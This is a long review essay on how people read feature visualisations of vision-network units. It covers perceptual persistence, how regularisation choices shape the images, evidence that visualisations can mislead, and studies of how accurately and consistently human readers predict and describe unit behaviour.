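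Bruner and Potter concluded that viewers form a hypothesis early and keep it because nothing obviously contradicts it for a while. The analyst who settles on "dog head" too soon does much the same. Their explanation suggests that telling people when they are wrong would help. Snodgrass and Hirshman tested this in 1991 with fragmented pictures, giving one group feedback after every guess, but the feedback did not significantly reduce the delay in recognition.

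Rohrlich and colleagues think the trouble lies in how viewers first organise the picture. Their example, from earlier work by Davison, is a photograph of a small black puppy on the grass with a dark shadow beneath it. Viewers who took the shadow for part of the animal's body guessed a bull, a hog or a grand piano. Learning that it isn't a bull doesn't help these viewers much, because every other guess that fits the same outline is also wrong.

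They tested this in seven experiments in which people saw increasingly clear versions of an object and guessed what it was after each one. In the first, 40 students looked at line drawings with up to five levels of blur. The final version was still blurred, but the researchers chose a level at which about 90% of people would recognise the object without seeing another version first. Seeing blurrier versions beforehand delayed recognition. In other experiments, pictures broken into fragments did not produce a significant delay. This fits the theory, since blur, unlike fragmentation, leaves large, coherent shapes that viewers can group wrongly. Seeing a blurred version for only 100 milliseconds could interfere with recognition, and the interference lasted at least 105 seconds.

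Brady and Oliva (2012), in *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception*, offer a different explanation, based on hybrid images. A hybrid combines the coarse shapes of one picture with the fine details of another, so it looks like the detailed picture from close up and the coarse one from far away. In their first experiment, eight people judged hybrids of two facial expressions, shown beside both original faces. They made some judgements standing still, at distances from half a metre to six metres, and others while walking, stopping when the hybrid looked equally like both faces.

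People who walked towards the picture stopped about where their judgements from a standstill predicted, and the 11 cm difference could easily have been chance. People who walked backwards went 107 cm past the predicted distance. At that point, a person standing still chose the detailed face only 23% of the time. This dependence on what the viewer has just seen is called perceptual hysteresis. A second experiment, with 18 seated people and pictures that grew or shrank on a screen, gave almost identical results. In a third, which used scenes instead of faces, the effect was smaller for people walking away, at 54 cm, and again almost absent for people approaching.

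The asymmetry is sensible. Someone who sees a tiger, then backs away until the stripes blur and it looks something like a dog, should still think it is a tiger, but someone who sees a dog in the distance and finds stripes on coming closer should change their mind. The participants did roughly this, keeping their reading as the image lost information and revising it as the image gained information.

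This seems to contradict Bruner and Potter, whose viewers also gradually received more information but did worse. Brady and Oliva attribute the conflict to the number of possible answers. A very blurred slide could be almost anything, and a viewer with one idea may not think of another, whereas Brady and Oliva's participants could see both candidates next to the hybrid. They conclude that people in the older experiments probably weighed the evidence properly among the hypotheses they had, but hadn't thought of the right one.

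The evidence for this is good but not decisive. A hybrid contains two real faces, so someone who sees the coarse one from far away hasn't organised the picture wrongly. A correct perception may be easier to give up than a wrongly organised one. The two explanations are also compatible, because a viewer who has organised the picture wrongly will find it hard to think of the right object. Both would explain why feedback failed in Snodgrass and Hirshman's experiment, where viewers learned that they were wrong but not what else the picture might be.

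All these experiments show that people recognise pictures late, which is a weaker result than showing that they refuse to change a reading. The pictures in Bruner and Potter's experiment never became completely sharp, so we don't know from it whether anyone would have kept a wrong guess when shown a clear photograph. An analyst who has formed an impression from a thumbnail is in one way worse off, because a feature visualisation may look just as odd when enlarged.

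### No photograph to settle the matter

A Mooney image is made from a photograph. If the photograph shows a tapir, looking at it helps the viewer see the tapir in the Mooney image and confirms that this reading is correct. A feature visualisation is generated from random noise, so there is no original picture to show what it depicts.

This makes it doubtful that the results of experiments on Mooney images apply to readings of feature visualisations. Dinishak discusses two standards by which a way of seeing an ambiguous figure might be right or wrong. The first is the figure itself. Someone who claims to see a skunk in the duck-rabbit should be able to say which part is the tail. The second is what the illustrator meant to draw. Readings of feature visualisations can meet the first standard, since an analyst who sees a dog's head can point to the eyes and the snout. The second hardly applies,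 because the researchers chose a unit and some constraints and didn't set out to draw a dog.

Dataset examples are the nearest thing a feature visualisation has to the source photograph of a Mooney image. If the photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show dogs, an analyst may start to see a dog in a visualisation that had looked like a tangle of fur. But the photographs are evidence about the unit and can't correct what the analyst sees in the picture. For example, the altered unit responds to feathers, but its picture is still of a donut.

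Feature visualisations have no original photograph, which could make readings either more or less stable. Without one, an analyst may never see the picture in one definite way, and their impression may drift. Or they may see something definite and keep it, because they never see a photograph that shows they have grouped the shapes wrongly. We can't tell from the experiments on other pictures which is more common. Unlike people looking at a Mooney image, analysts can run the optimisation again from different noise and compare several pictures of the same unit. A head that appears in only one of them is probably an accident.

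Some readings begin as inferences rather than as seeing-as. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arrived at "fur texture" for unit 143 by comparing several images and noticing what they had in common, which is closer to what Wittgenstein calls interpreting. He distinguishes seeing an animal in a picture from merely knowing what the picture is meant to be, as when someone reads it like a blueprint. An analyst who identifies whiskers and a car bonnet by going through a visualisation part by part may be doing the latter. If so, the reading was a hypothesis from the start, and the difficulty of unseeing doesn't apply to it.

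At the other extreme, some feature visualisations are so clear that it is odd to speak of seeing them as anything. Wittgenstein remarks that nobody can try to see an ordinary picture of a lion as a lion. An analyst with such a picture will just say "a dog's head", as someone who has only ever seen the rabbit in the duck-rabbit figure will just say "a rabbit". It is an open question how often analysts see a reading, work it out, or do some of each. Many quick first impressions probably begin as seeing-as, but many careful labels probably do not.

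### Whether belief has to follow

People can see something without believing it. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length, and an analyst who can't stop seeing a dog's head may still stop believing that the unit detects dog heads. Seeing and believing can also differ without an illusion, as they do with ambiguous figures. Dinishak uses Wittgenstein's double cross, which people can see either as a white cross on a black ground or as a black cross on a white ground. Someone who sees the black cross, and knows that the figure is ambiguous, doesn't come to believe that it is a black cross on a white ground.

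Ordinary pictures don't force beliefs on people either. Briscoe holds that looking at a painting is the same kind of experience as looking at a real scene, with solid objects at different depths, but he accepts that someone looking at Bruegel's *The Peasant Wedding* has no tendency to believe that the guests are really there. His explanation is that a picture doesn't specify the absolute distance of its objects. This is of limited help to the analyst, because the belief at issue is about a unit in a network, and a picture of a dog might encourage that belief without producing any illusion of a real dog.

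Viewers are more likely to believe what they see in a picture when they don't realise it can be seen another way. Dinishak contrasts seeing the double cross with mistaking a bird for a plane. Someone who makes that mistake says "It's a plane!" and believes it, because from their point of view there is only one thing to see. An analyst who has never heard that feature visualisations can mislead may just as readily believe that the unit responds to what they see in the picture. An analyst who knows about the donut and the feathers can say "I see a donut" without deciding what the unit responds to. The argument for persistence therefore needs the further premise that analysts believe the unit responds to whatever they see in the picture, and a little training could make that premise false.

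People can often change which aspect of a picture they see when asked, but they can't change a belief that way. An analyst can reasonably be asked to see an image as fur, but would need evidence to believe that the unit detects fur. In this respect the argument is backwards, because it rests on the assumption that seeing is the hard part of a reading to change and that belief would be flexible without it. Beliefs can also outlast the evidence for them when no picture is involved, as the firefighter experiment showed, so what an analyst sees may have little to do with why they keep a bad label.

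There is a better way to connect seeing with persistence, and it comes from the work on blurred pictures. What an analyst sees first may determine which other readings occur to them. Take again the invented analyst who learned that an image of fur with no head strongly activated the unit, a result with a likelihood of 0.1 under "dog head" and 0.7 under "fur". Now suppose that the dog's head is so vivid that "fur" never enters the analyst's mind. In effect, "dog head" starts at 1 and "fur" at 0, and Bayes' rule gives

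P(dog head | image) = (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.7) = 1

The analyst can follow the rule without changing their confidence, however many such images they see. If a colleague then suggests "fur" and the analyst gives it a probability of 0.05, the same image should reduce the probability of "dog head" from 0.95 to 0.73, and a second, independent image of equal strength should reduce it to 0.28. The analyst could still see the dog's head throughout these changes in probability.

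## How choices in making the image shape the reading

The choices a researcher makes when producing a feature visualisation affect what an analyst first sees in it. The researcher decides whether to maximise one neuron, a whole channel or the score for a class, which kinds of image to penalise and how heavily, when to stop the optimisation, and which results to show. The analyst may know nothing about these choices. They may be unable to avoid seeing a dog's head in the image, but a different penalty might have produced an image in which nobody would see a dog.

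An analyst who distrusts a first impression can look at the picture again, but that won't show them what another penalty would have produced.

### From speckle to a legible picture

The speckle that fills an unconstrained image consists of high-frequency patterns, which change from light to dark over a few pixels. According to *Feature Visualization*, some of what the unit detects appears if the optimisation runs for long enough, but the fine patterns still dominate. The article ranks the remedies by how strongly they constrain the image. Weak constraints leave the image less connected to any input the network receives in use, while strong ones make it more realistic but risk adding things that have nothing to do with the unit.

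Frequency penalties, such as the one on total variation, constrain the image fairly weakly. They remove speckle but also suppress real edges. Jitter, which shifts, turns or rescales the image slightly at each step, is a stronger constraint. Learned priors are the strongest of the three, using a second model trained on real images to keep the search close to pictures that look like photographs. The results are the most realistic, but it may be unclear which model a detail came from. For example, if the picture shows a dog on a lawn, the second model may have supplied the lawn.

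*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the older penalties and jitter fail on large modern networks, however many transformations researchers apply. Fel and colleagues also reject learned priors, because these make it impossible to separate the network's contribution to the image from the prior's. Their own method treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). It fixes the magnitudes at their average for ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases, so the image has a typical photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail, whichever unit is being visualised. They chose this constraint partly because experiments had shown that people recognise objects by phase more than by magnitude, so a fact about human vision helped to determine how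 the images look.

Visualising features from sparse autoencoders still requires measures to suppress high-frequency noise. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features in image-generating models, combines four techniques to do this.

Zhou and colleagues show mathematically why a constraint adds something of its own to the picture. The standard method looks for the image with the highest value of a(x) − λR(x), the unit's activation minus the weighted penalty. Taking the exponential doesn't change which image wins, and it splits the expression into two factors:

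exp[a(x) − λR(x)] = exp[a(x)] × exp[−λR(x)]

The second factor acts as a prior probability over images and doesn't depend on the unit. It is high for images the researcher counts as natural and low for the rest. The finished picture is the most probable image under the two factors together, so it reflects both what activates the unit and what the researcher counts as natural.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that only three images are possible, and that the researcher tries three values of λ:

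| Image | Activation | Penalty | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle | 20 | 10 | **15** | 0 | −30 |
| Dog's head | 12 | 2 | 11 | **8** | 2 |
| Brown blur | 7 | 0.5 | 6.75 | 6 | **4.5** |

Depending on λ, an analyst who saw only the winning image might call the same unit uninterpretable, a dog-head detector or a detector of brown. The dog's head wins when λ is between 1 and about 3.3. A researcher who tried many values of λ would learn how much the reading depends on it, but an analyst can't learn this from one finished picture.

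Zhou and colleagues generated images for one sparse autoencoder feature while also rewarding resemblance to a fixed text description. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the score for matching the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed greatly. People who saw only the first or only the last image could read the same feature differently, even though its activation was nearly the same for both.

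### What legibility costs

Offert (2017) argues in *I know it when I see it* that an intuitive reading of a network always rests on two earlier technical interpretations. One is dimensionality reduction, which translates the network's internal states into something visible, since they are points in a space with too many dimensions for anyone to imagine. The other is regularisation, which expresses those states in terms of natural images.

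The point about dimensions applies better to a scatter plot than to a feature visualisation, since an image is made of many thousands of numbers. But a feature visualisation loses information in a similar way, because one image represents a unit's responses to every possible image.

Offert also doubts that networks represent things for which people have concepts. He calls their internal states "non-concepts", which people can describe only by what they are not. His example is a network that Yahoo built to detect pornography. The researcher Gabriel Goh generated images that it rated least pornographic, which showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. An image doesn't have to be pastoral to be non-pornographic, and Goh concluded that the training data had probably included such landscapes as negative examples. Some of the scenery may also have come from the learned image generator that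 Goh used. An analyst who saw only the pictures might have concluded that the network had a unit for countryside.

Offert recommends showing many images instead of a single one. This helps when the images differ in ways that matter, as they did for the unit that turned out to respond to fur. But if every image was made with the same penalty, they all share its bias, so comparing them does little to show whether the penalty produced what they have in common.

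Critics working between computer science and visual studies argue that making a feature visualisation easier to read makes it less faithful to the network. The noisy image is the closest to what most strongly activates the unit, and each constraint that makes it more legible takes it further from how the network represents the world. On this view, a feature visualisation is closer to an illustration than a photograph, because it doesn't record machine vision the way a photograph records a scene. These critics call such images "technical metapictures", adapting the art theorist W. J. T. Mitchell's term for pictures about pictures. The images are about machine seeing, but they translate it into a human way of seeing that the network doesn't have.

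The trade-off is real, but it may be less strict than this suggests. Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of making images for 100 randomly chosen features, after adjusting each method to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models saw four images per feature without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The people gave an average of 2.92 to images made with Zhou and colleagues' own method, which uses a learned prior, and 1.92 to images made with Fel and colleagues' method. The descriptions also varied slightly less for the new method.

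Legibility therefore rose by a point with almost no change in activation. This doesn't refute the critics, because high activation is only one part of fidelity, and the experiment with the text description shows that content can change greatly while activation stays level. Zhou and colleagues warn that a prior based on natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that are important to how the network works. Analysts may agree more about clearer pictures partly because they all see the same misleading detail.

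### Exploring and confirming

Researchers also adjust the methods themselves. According to an essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on making AI understandable, "iterative tweaking" happens at two levels. The computer adjusts pixels until the unit responds strongly, and researchers adjust the procedure until the pictures make sense to them, keeping only the changes that make the pictures more intelligible.

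Papers describe these choices quite openly. *Feature Visualization* reports optimising a class's raw score rather than its probability because the images look better, and it uses hand-picked examples to show that random combinations of neurons can be interpretable. Geirhos and colleagues, who are sceptical of the method, stopped the optimisation for each of six pictures in one set when it "visually looked best". This was after 512 steps for three of them, 32 for one and 6 for two, and they noted that there is no principled way to choose.

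The essay compares this with the difference between exploratory and confirmatory analysis in psychology. A psychologist who tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result has found something to investigate but hasn't tested a hypothesis. In feature visualisation, the network corresponds to the data, the procedure to the analysis, the picture to the result, and the researcher's sense that the picture is intelligible to statistical significance. If researchers discard procedures that give unintelligible pictures, the remaining pictures can't show that networks are made of intelligible units.

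This objection is convincing against that general claim but weaker against a particular label. A researcher might adjust the settings until pictures in general look clear, then use the same settings for every unit. If one picture then shows a dog and another a car, the tuning can't easily explain the difference, which probably comes from the network.

A clear picture can be weaker evidence for a reading if the researcher adjusts the settings separately for each picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under fixed settings a dog-head unit would give a clear picture of a dog with probability 0.6, and any other unit would do so with probability 0.1. The picture is then six times as likely if the dog-head reading is right, so an analyst who gave that reading a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.86. If the researcher keeps adjusting the settings until something recognisable appears,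 the probabilities of a clear picture might become 0.9 and 0.45. The picture is then only twice as likely if the reading is right, and the analyst should raise the probability only to 0.67. An analyst who assumed fixed settings and later learns about the adjustments should therefore lower their confidence from 0.86 to 0.67, even though the picture is the same.

Both the essay and Geirhos and colleagues still see a use for these pictures. The essay regards exploration as a necessary first step when nobody yet has a clear hypothesis, and suggests that a legible picture shows the aspect of a unit's behaviour that is easiest to understand. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the pictures for exploratory but not confirmatory uses, and always alongside other methods. A reading based only on such a picture is a hypothesis, and an analyst who treats it as an established result will demand too much evidence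 before giving it up.

### When the picture and the unit disagree

As the donut unit showed, someone with access to a network can change its feature visualisations while it still responds to photographs as before. In another network, Geirhos and colleagues made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy on ImageNet. They accept that such tampering may rarely be plausible, but conclude that an auditor shouldn't rely on feature visualisations of somebody else's network.

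Their test of an ordinary network is more relevant to most readings. They used units in the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for a known class. For ten classes, they fed feature visualisations into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, so the activations for a "cat" visualisation were about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. Scores rose only in the last third.

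A reviewer suggested that the visualisations might fail only because they are unlike the training images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested photographs from two other collections, one of which contained none of the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections still produced far more similar activations than the visualisations did, except in the last few layers. So an ordinary change of image source can't explain the result, though a much larger difference might.

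This is strong evidence that the pictures do not show how the network processes photographs. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they show what makes a unit respond, because two images can excite the same unit through different paths in the network. The comparison also covered only one network and one standard way of making the pictures. Passing it would not prove a reading right. For example, if a unit responds to grass and its picture shows realistic cows on grass, the picture could pass while the analyst wrongly reads the unit as a cow detector.

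Geirhos and colleagues also asked what someone could predict from the images that activate a unit most and least. In a series of images that changes gradually from a blank square to a dog's head, one unit might stay inactive until halfway and then rise to its maximum at the dog's head. Another might reach its maximum by halfway and stay there. Both units are at their minimum for the blank square and their maximum for the dog's head, so an analyst who has only those two images can't tell which unit they have, or whether it would be inactive or fully active at the halfway image.

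They proved that this problem is general. If the unit could be any function that a neural network can compute, no way of interpreting the extreme images guarantees a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint of the unit's range. It doesn't help to know that the function always rises, or that it consists of straight pieces. Reliable prediction needs much stronger assumptions, such as that the unit is a straight-line function of a single number. The same reasoning applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, so replacing synthetic images with real ones doesn't solve the problem.

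### What survives the constraints

Defenders of feature visualisation can answer that the constraints remove noise without removing information. *Feature Visualization* describes the high-frequency patterns as a kind of cheating, ways of activating neurons that do not occur in real life. The patterns seem to arise partly because networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values. Working backwards through these steps to find how each pixel should change produces a checkerboard. On this account, a penalty on fine patterns removes a by-product of the method.

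The Explainable Intelligent Systems essay replies that nobody has conclusively shown such patterns to be absent from natural images, so a network might really use them. Whether they should be removed depends on what the analyst wants to claim. It is reasonable to exclude images that could never be photographs if the claim is about photographs, but a claim about everything that can excite the unit has to cover the excluded patterns too. An analyst could include the constraint in the reading by saying "among fairly smooth images, this unit responds most to dog heads", though the wording is clumsy.

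A constrained image can be more informative than an unconstrained one, at least for units much simpler than those in real networks. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation might make reliable prediction possible for affine functions, which add up weighted inputs and a constant. An invented unit might have three input pixels, weighted 5, 1 and −2, each ranging from −1 to 1. Without a penalty, the best image is (1, 1, −1), which shows the sign of each weight but not that the first pixel matters five times as much as the second. If the researcher subtracts five times the sum of the squared pixel values, the best image becomes (0.5, 0.1, −0.2), which is proportional to the weights.

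People also predict the behaviour of real units from these pictures well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict their proof that no method of prediction works for every possible function. A person's guesses may suit the units that training happens to produce but fail on other units with the same pictures. The researchers leave open how often training produces units that suit people's guesses. In a small follow-up with 84 units, they found that people did better on units for which the optimisation began along a straighter path (a correlation of −0.36 between the turning angle and people's performance). They call this result preliminary, and another measure of straightness showed no relationship. Still, success with real units is good evidence that the pictures keep some information about them, though it doesn't guarantee this for any particular unit.

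Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied feature visualisation to a model that predicts activity in the human brain. Earlier research had already established what many brain regions respond to, so the images could be checked against those findings. They obtained face-like features for a region that responds to faces, straight-line patterns for one that responds to places, and streaks suggesting movement for one that responds to motion. They used identical settings for all seven regions they studied, so tuning for legibility can't easily explain why the images differed in the expected ways. However, the researchers knew what to expect, which may have made a vague shape look more like a face. The optimised images also drove the face region's predicted response about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did, so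 they were exaggerations and not typical examples.

### Readings as joint products

If the picture depends on the network, the method and the person who judges whether it looks right, perhaps the reading is a product of all three. Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) defend a view of this kind in *Emergent, not Immanent*. They draw on agential realism, a philosophy that Karen Barad developed partly from the physicist Niels Bohr's work on quantum measurement. Bohr held that what an experimenter observes depends on the measuring arrangement. For example, light appears as waves in one arrangement and as particles in another. Barad concluded more generally that observer, instrument and object don't exist as separate things before they meet in a particular practice. In Barad's view, each practice sets the boundaries between them, which makes some things visible and excludes others.

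Morreale and colleagues apply this to explanations of AI. They reject the assumption that a network already contains a meaning that a good enough tool could uncover. They write that "there is no stable edge detector neuron", only an activation that seems related to edges given prior knowledge and technical conventions. They want researchers to present several interpretations together, and think an explanation becomes more credible when different methods repeatedly converge on it.

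This view describes well how feature visualisations are made. The penalty, the stopping point and the analyst's familiarity with dogs all help to produce the reading "dog head". But it is less clear whether the view allows that reading to be wrong. If nothing about the unit is settled before someone interprets it, there seems to be no fact about the unit that an analyst could get wrong.

Morreale and colleagues criticise readings as mistaken. Researchers had labelled a group of features in a language model "Michael Jordan", but some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. Morreale and colleagues cite this as an example of how such groupings are prone to error. Their criticism works only if the activations can be evidence against the label, whatever the researchers thought they had found.

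A moderate version of the view can allow that a reading may be wrong. The analyst's interests and the method help determine which question a reading answers, but once the network, the image and the unit are fixed, the activation doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A reading that predicts a high activation is wrong if the activation is low. Barad's stronger claim, that the object has no determinate character outside the practice, makes it harder to explain how a reading could be wrong. Agreement between methods doesn't supply the explanation, since methods with similar priors may make the same mistake.

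The moderate version also affects what should count as a change of mind. An analyst who says "dog head" about a picture made with one penalty and "fur" about a picture made with another may have answered two different questions. But if both readings are claims about how the unit responds to photographs, they conflict. They imply different responses to a photograph of fur with no head in it, so the analyst can settle the conflict by running that photograph through the network.

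## What readers of feature visualisations agree on

Most experiments on readers measure accuracy. People study pictures of a unit, predict its response to new photographs, and are scored on how often their predictions match the response measured by running those photographs through the network. Few researchers have compared different people's readings of the same unit, and hardly any have asked the same person about the same unit twice.

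### Predicting a unit's response

Borowski and colleagues tested ten people, all familiar with convolutional networks. On each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet, nine that activated it least, and two new photographs, one from each extreme. They chose the new photograph they thought would activate the channel strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. They scored 92% when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing.

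The researchers made the task as easy as they could, so 82% is roughly the best people can do with these synthetic images. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment compared 10 experts with 13 lay people and found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.44). With so few people, a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but the task doesn't require much knowledge of networks. People did slightly better on channels hand-picked for their clear pictures than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't significant for either kind of reference image.

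A correct choice doesn't show how someone reads a unit. An analyst who thinks that a unit detects dog heads and one who thinks that it detects fur would both choose a photograph of a poodle over one of a bridge. Some participants could choose correctly without any reading of the unit, by ruling out a photograph that clearly resembled the least activating images. Borowski and colleagues say that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and couldn't see how the participants had done it.

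A later task required a more specific prediction. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activated a unit, made two copies of each, and covered part of each copy with a square 40% as wide as the image. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it reduced the activation least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dog heads should choose the copy in which the head is still visible.

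People who had seen synthetic images of the unit were right 67 or 68% of the time (the paper gives both figures). People who had instead seen photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch were right 66 to 67% of the time. Those who had seen no reference images were right 60% of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, without any information about the unit, gave the right answer 63% of the time. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the two lead authors, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better.

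The same researchers also repeated the original two-photograph task online. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images was larger there than in the laboratory:

| Task | Participants | Synthetic images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Two photographs, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
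| Two photographs, with only one reference image | 23 | 65% | 73% | Not tested |
| Two photographs, online | 260 | 65% | 84% | Not tested |
| Two partly covered copies, online | 50 per condition | 67–68% | 66–67% | 60% |

All of these figures are for GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to read, since a network with more units might not have to represent several things with each one. They used nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 online participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between one million and 400 million images. None was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were harder to read.

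They also made the two-photograph task slightly harder by choosing photographs with less extreme activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic reference images and dropped sharply with photographs as references. The units that people had found easiest in the original task were not reliably the easiest in the harder one. A reading that distinguishes the photographs that activate a unit most from those that activate it least may therefore reveal little about how the unit responds to images in between.

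### Whether people make the same choices

Two people who are each right 67% of the time may make the same mistakes or different ones. To find out how often people's choices matched in the task with covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues used a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of trials on which two people made the same choice, and p_e is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Average kappa was at most 0.40 in every comparison, both between people and between people and simple rules. If both sides choose each option equally often, p_e is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.40 means they made the same choice on 70% of trials.

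Agreement was fairly low among people who had seen synthetic images. It was higher among those who had seen ordinary photographs, perhaps because photographs are more familiar and people use them in more similar ways.

Some agreement is inevitable if people are often right. Two people who are each right on a random 67% of trials will make the same choice 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.12. But a higher kappa doesn't necessarily mean that they read the unit the same way. Suppose a third of the trials are so easy that everyone gets them right, and everyone guesses on the rest. Accuracy is again 67%, but kappa rises to 0.33, even though nobody knows what most of the units respond to.

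People can also agree for reasons unrelated to the unit. The highest agreement in the study was between participants and a program that predicts where people will look in a photograph. The program had no information about the unit and chose the copy in which the more eye-catching area was still visible. Participants may therefore have agreed with one another partly because the same areas of a photograph stood out to them.

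For one of the 18 units, participants scored clearly below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, so they must have tended to make the same wrong choices.

### Asking the same people twice

Borowski and colleagues came closest to testing whether readings change, although this wasn't their aim. Before and after the main task in their second experiment, participants saw synthetic images of a channel beside photographs that strongly activated it. They used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of the photographs. Everyone rated the same three channels, one each from a low, middle and high layer, chosen because their pictures seemed easy to interpret.

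The average ratings were close to neutral, and individuals differed widely. After the task, the average rose significantly for only one of the three channels, the middle-layer one, and the rise was small. In conversations about the experiments, four participants said their first "gut feeling" about the synthetic images was more reliable.

These results don't show whether people's readings were stable. Participants used the slider to rate how intuitive the pictures felt, and they did not have to say what the channel detected. A participant could have read a channel as "dog head" both times but raised the rating from −20 to 40 because the strange style had become familiar, or switched from "dog head" to "fur" without changing the rating. The remark about gut feelings concerns which impressions people trusted. It doesn't show that they kept their first impressions or that those impressions were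 right.

The first experiment ended with a small test of repeatability. For each kind of reference image, participants repeated the three trials they had been most confident about and the three they had been least confident about. They mostly made the same choices again with both synthetic images and photographs, but were less consistent without reference images. However, the repeats took place in the same session, and many participants said they remembered the trials. They would remember less in a second session weeks later. Even then, someone could make the same choice both times but interpret the unit differently.

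The repeated trials also give weak evidence about whether people revise their readings, because participants had been told the right answer the first time and could correct their mistakes if they remembered it. Accuracy rose on the repeated trials without reference images and rose a little on those with photographs, but fell slightly on those with synthetic images. Participants who saw synthetic images may have trusted them over the feedback, or forgotten the feedback. The slight fall could also be chance, since there were only 60 repeated trials of each kind.

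Larger studies have avoided testing people more than once. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel barred repeat participants so that practice wouldn't affect the results, and rejected 10,570 responses for this reason alone. The precaution was sensible in a study of accuracy, but it means the main dataset can't show whether anyone would give the same answer again.

### Describing units in words

A choice between two photographs reveals little about what someone thinks a unit detects, but a description reveals more. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) presents MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset of about 60,000 descriptions covering some 20,000 units from seven networks. Three people described each unit. They saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the most active regions highlighted, and summarised in one sentence what the regions showed,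 which took most of them about 30 seconds.

The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to match each word in one sentence to the word closest in meaning in another. Average agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. Identical sentences score 1, so these averages look very low.

The descriptions themselves are more mixed. For one unit, the three annotators wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". They used different words, but most readers would say they agreed. For another unit, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three might be fair descriptions of the same 15 images, but they lead to different predictions. A unit that responds to long, thin objects should respond to a garden hose, whereas a detector of brown snakes might not.

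The dataset has since drawn a striking criticism. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, wanted to use the human descriptions as correct answers for testing programs that label units automatically. They selected 103 units for which at least two of the three descriptions were similar, and compared the labels from three programs with the human descriptions. They then tried giving every unit the label "depictions". On average, this useless label was closer to the human descriptions than the labels from any of the programs, on all three measures of similarity:

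| Measure of similarity | "Depictions" and human descriptions | Best program and human descriptions | Human descriptions with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.786 | 0.777 | 0.788 |
| MPNet | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 0.854 | 0.849 | 0.848 |

The label didn't score highest in every layer, and some margins are small. (The BERTScores are also much higher than those in the original study, probably because researchers can report the measure raw or rescaled.) More surprisingly, the last column shows that "depictions" was closer to the annotators' descriptions than those descriptions were to one another on two of the three measures. These units were also chosen because two of the annotators had agreed, so the other units would probably show less agreement.

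Bai and colleagues attribute the low scores to noise and disagreement among the annotators, and conclude that the dataset is unreliable as a set of correct answers. But the scores are also low partly because of the measures used. "Depictions" is true of any picture, so a measure that gives credit for it is bad at detecting whether two people said the same thing about a unit. The low scores therefore don't show that the annotators disagreed about most units. Having people judge whether pairs of descriptions make the same claim would be slow but much more informative.

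A generic description may score well because it at least roughly matches what each annotator wrote. MILAN, the labelling program that Hernandez and colleagues trained on the dataset, seems to benefit from this. On four networks, its descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 against the human ones, while the annotators scored 0.17 to 0.27 against each other. The two sets of scores may not be exactly comparable, but MILAN's descriptions were also shorter, averaging 2.7 words compared with the annotators' 4.5, and used a much smaller vocabulary.

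The dataset also has two limits that better measures wouldn't remove. Hernandez and colleagues asked what the highlighted regions of the images showed, so an annotator could answer well without believing anything about the unit. The annotators didn't see any synthetic images made by feature visualisation, so their agreement can't show how far people agree when they read such images.

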